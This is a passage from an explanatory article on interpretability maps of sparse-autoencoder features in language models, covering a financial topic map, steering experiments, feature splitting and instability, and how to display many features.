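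The selection still allows features with several meanings. Chen and colleagues estimate that a feature can pass even if its activity is spread over about ten of the 46 topics. Each feature gets only one label, so a feature for both "leverage" and "mergers" would appear under just one of them, much like a polysemantic neuron.

UMAP arranged the features by the similarity of their directions, but it also used their topic labels. It reduced the weight of links between features with different labels to 2.8% of what it would otherwise have been. Features with the same label would therefore tend to group together even if their directions had little in common. Chen and colleagues state that the visible separation is not an independent test of whether the topics make sense.

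They then used the map to compare which features are active when the model reads the same newspaper article but has to answer different questions. The article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost an important client. When the question was about the S&P 500 stock index, passive investing accounted for 12% of the displayed activity and equity markets for 7%. When it was about employment, human resources accounted for 15% and unemployment for 5%.

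The contrast looks sensible, but the display exaggerates it. The display subtracts each feature's usual activation for the question, then subtracts the feature's average over all 14 questions about the article and hides anything below zero. If a feature's activation after the first step is 50 for 13 of the questions and 54 for the 14th, the display shows 3.7 for the 14th and nothing for the others, although the feature is almost equally active for all 14. Chen and colleagues note that the percentages are shares of this extra activity, and that one article can't show how common the pattern is.

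Better support for the labels comes from steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's vectors while it writes. If **r** is the residual stream and **d***<sub>j</sub>* the direction of feature *j*, the model continues from

$$\mathbf{r}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where *α* sets the strength. Chen and colleagues asked the model for three financial or economic concepts and steered it with the top three features for each topic, one at a time. Features labelled "derivatives" produced words such as "option" and "straddle", while those labelled "governance" produced "board" and "succession". The words matched the label for nearly every topic. This tests only three features per topic, at a high strength, but it does show that their labels describe what the features do as well as when they are active.

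The tools differ both in how they select features and in what makes two features close:

| Tool | How features get in | What makes them close |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's maps | Whole lists, or neighbours of one feature | Directions |
| Neuronpedia's search | Descriptions | Descriptions (a ranked list, not a map) |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | Descriptions | Directions |
| Financial map | Activity on texts about 46 topics | Directions and topic labels |
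| Biology graph | Activity on three textbooks, then a check of each feature | Co-activation |

Only the biology graph is a co-activation map in the same sense as NeuroCartography's. On the other maps, neighbouring features may not fire on the same texts.

### Whose list of features?

A network's neurons are fixed once training ends, but its learned features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained, including its data, settings and random starting point. Yan and colleagues cite findings that these features are unstable. A cluster on the map might therefore be missing after the autoencoder is retrained.

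The features also depend on the length of the list, and a longer list tends to split them into more specific ones. Suppose a list has room for only one shared "weekday" feature instead of separate "Monday" and "Tuesday" features. The shared feature's direction would be halfway between the other two. When the model's vector contains "Monday" at 10, which is (8, 6, 0, 0), the closest approximation using the shared feature is (8, 3, 3, 0), a squared error of 18. With separate features the error is zero, and still only one feature is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a feature for San Francisco in the list of one million became two features in the list of four million and eleven in the list of 34 million.

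Splitting affects the two main kinds of map differently. When one feature splits into "Monday" and "Tuesday", the new features have similar directions, so they appear as neighbouring points on a map of directions. On a co-activation map they may end up far apart, because they rarely fire in the same sentence and are connected only through features such as "meeting" that fire with both. Someone who compares co-activation maps made from a short and a long list of features could mistake this separation for a change in how the model represents days.

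One reply is that a longer list of features is like a higher zoom level, and neither level is wrong. Winnicki and colleagues apply this idea by arranging their features in a hierarchy and merging related ones into a single node when the graph for a sentence gets too dense. Researchers can also measure the instability. Directions from two autoencoders for the same layer share a space, so researchers can match features by cosine similarity or put both sets on one map, as Anthropic did with lists of different sizes. A cluster with features from only one autoencoder deserves less trust.

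Others defend learned features as useful. Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose between two equally risky projects, one clearly more profitable. When prompts told the model to be increasingly averse to risk, it eventually chose the worse project. When the researchers steered it with a "risk aversion" feature instead, it kept choosing the better one. Steering also changed far fewer other features than prompting did. The choice of project is better evidence than the number of features changed, because adding one feature's direction should mostly change that feature when the same autoencoder measures the changes. But the study compared steering with prompting, and Yan and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders steered models less well than simpler methods.

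### Too many points to read

A square map 1,000 pixels wide has fewer than eight pixels for each of 131,072 features, so most points would be tiny and overlap. The 7,278 features that Chen and colleagues selected would have about 137 pixels each, enough for a small visible dot. All three recent tools reduce the number of features before drawing anything, and Yan and colleagues doubt that showing every feature at once is meaningful when many are of poor quality.

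Showing only selected features makes a map readable, but it also removes features nobody thought to look for. The watermark neurons stood out on NeuroCartography's map because the map included every neuron. A map of 46 financial topics would not show a feature for watermarks or for a printing error in the articles. The biology filter would also remove such a feature, unless it were typical of biology. A simple remedy would be to add a few hundred randomly chosen features in grey. Most would be uninteresting, but a grey point in the middle of a financial cluster, or a separate, tight group of grey points, would be worth inspecting.
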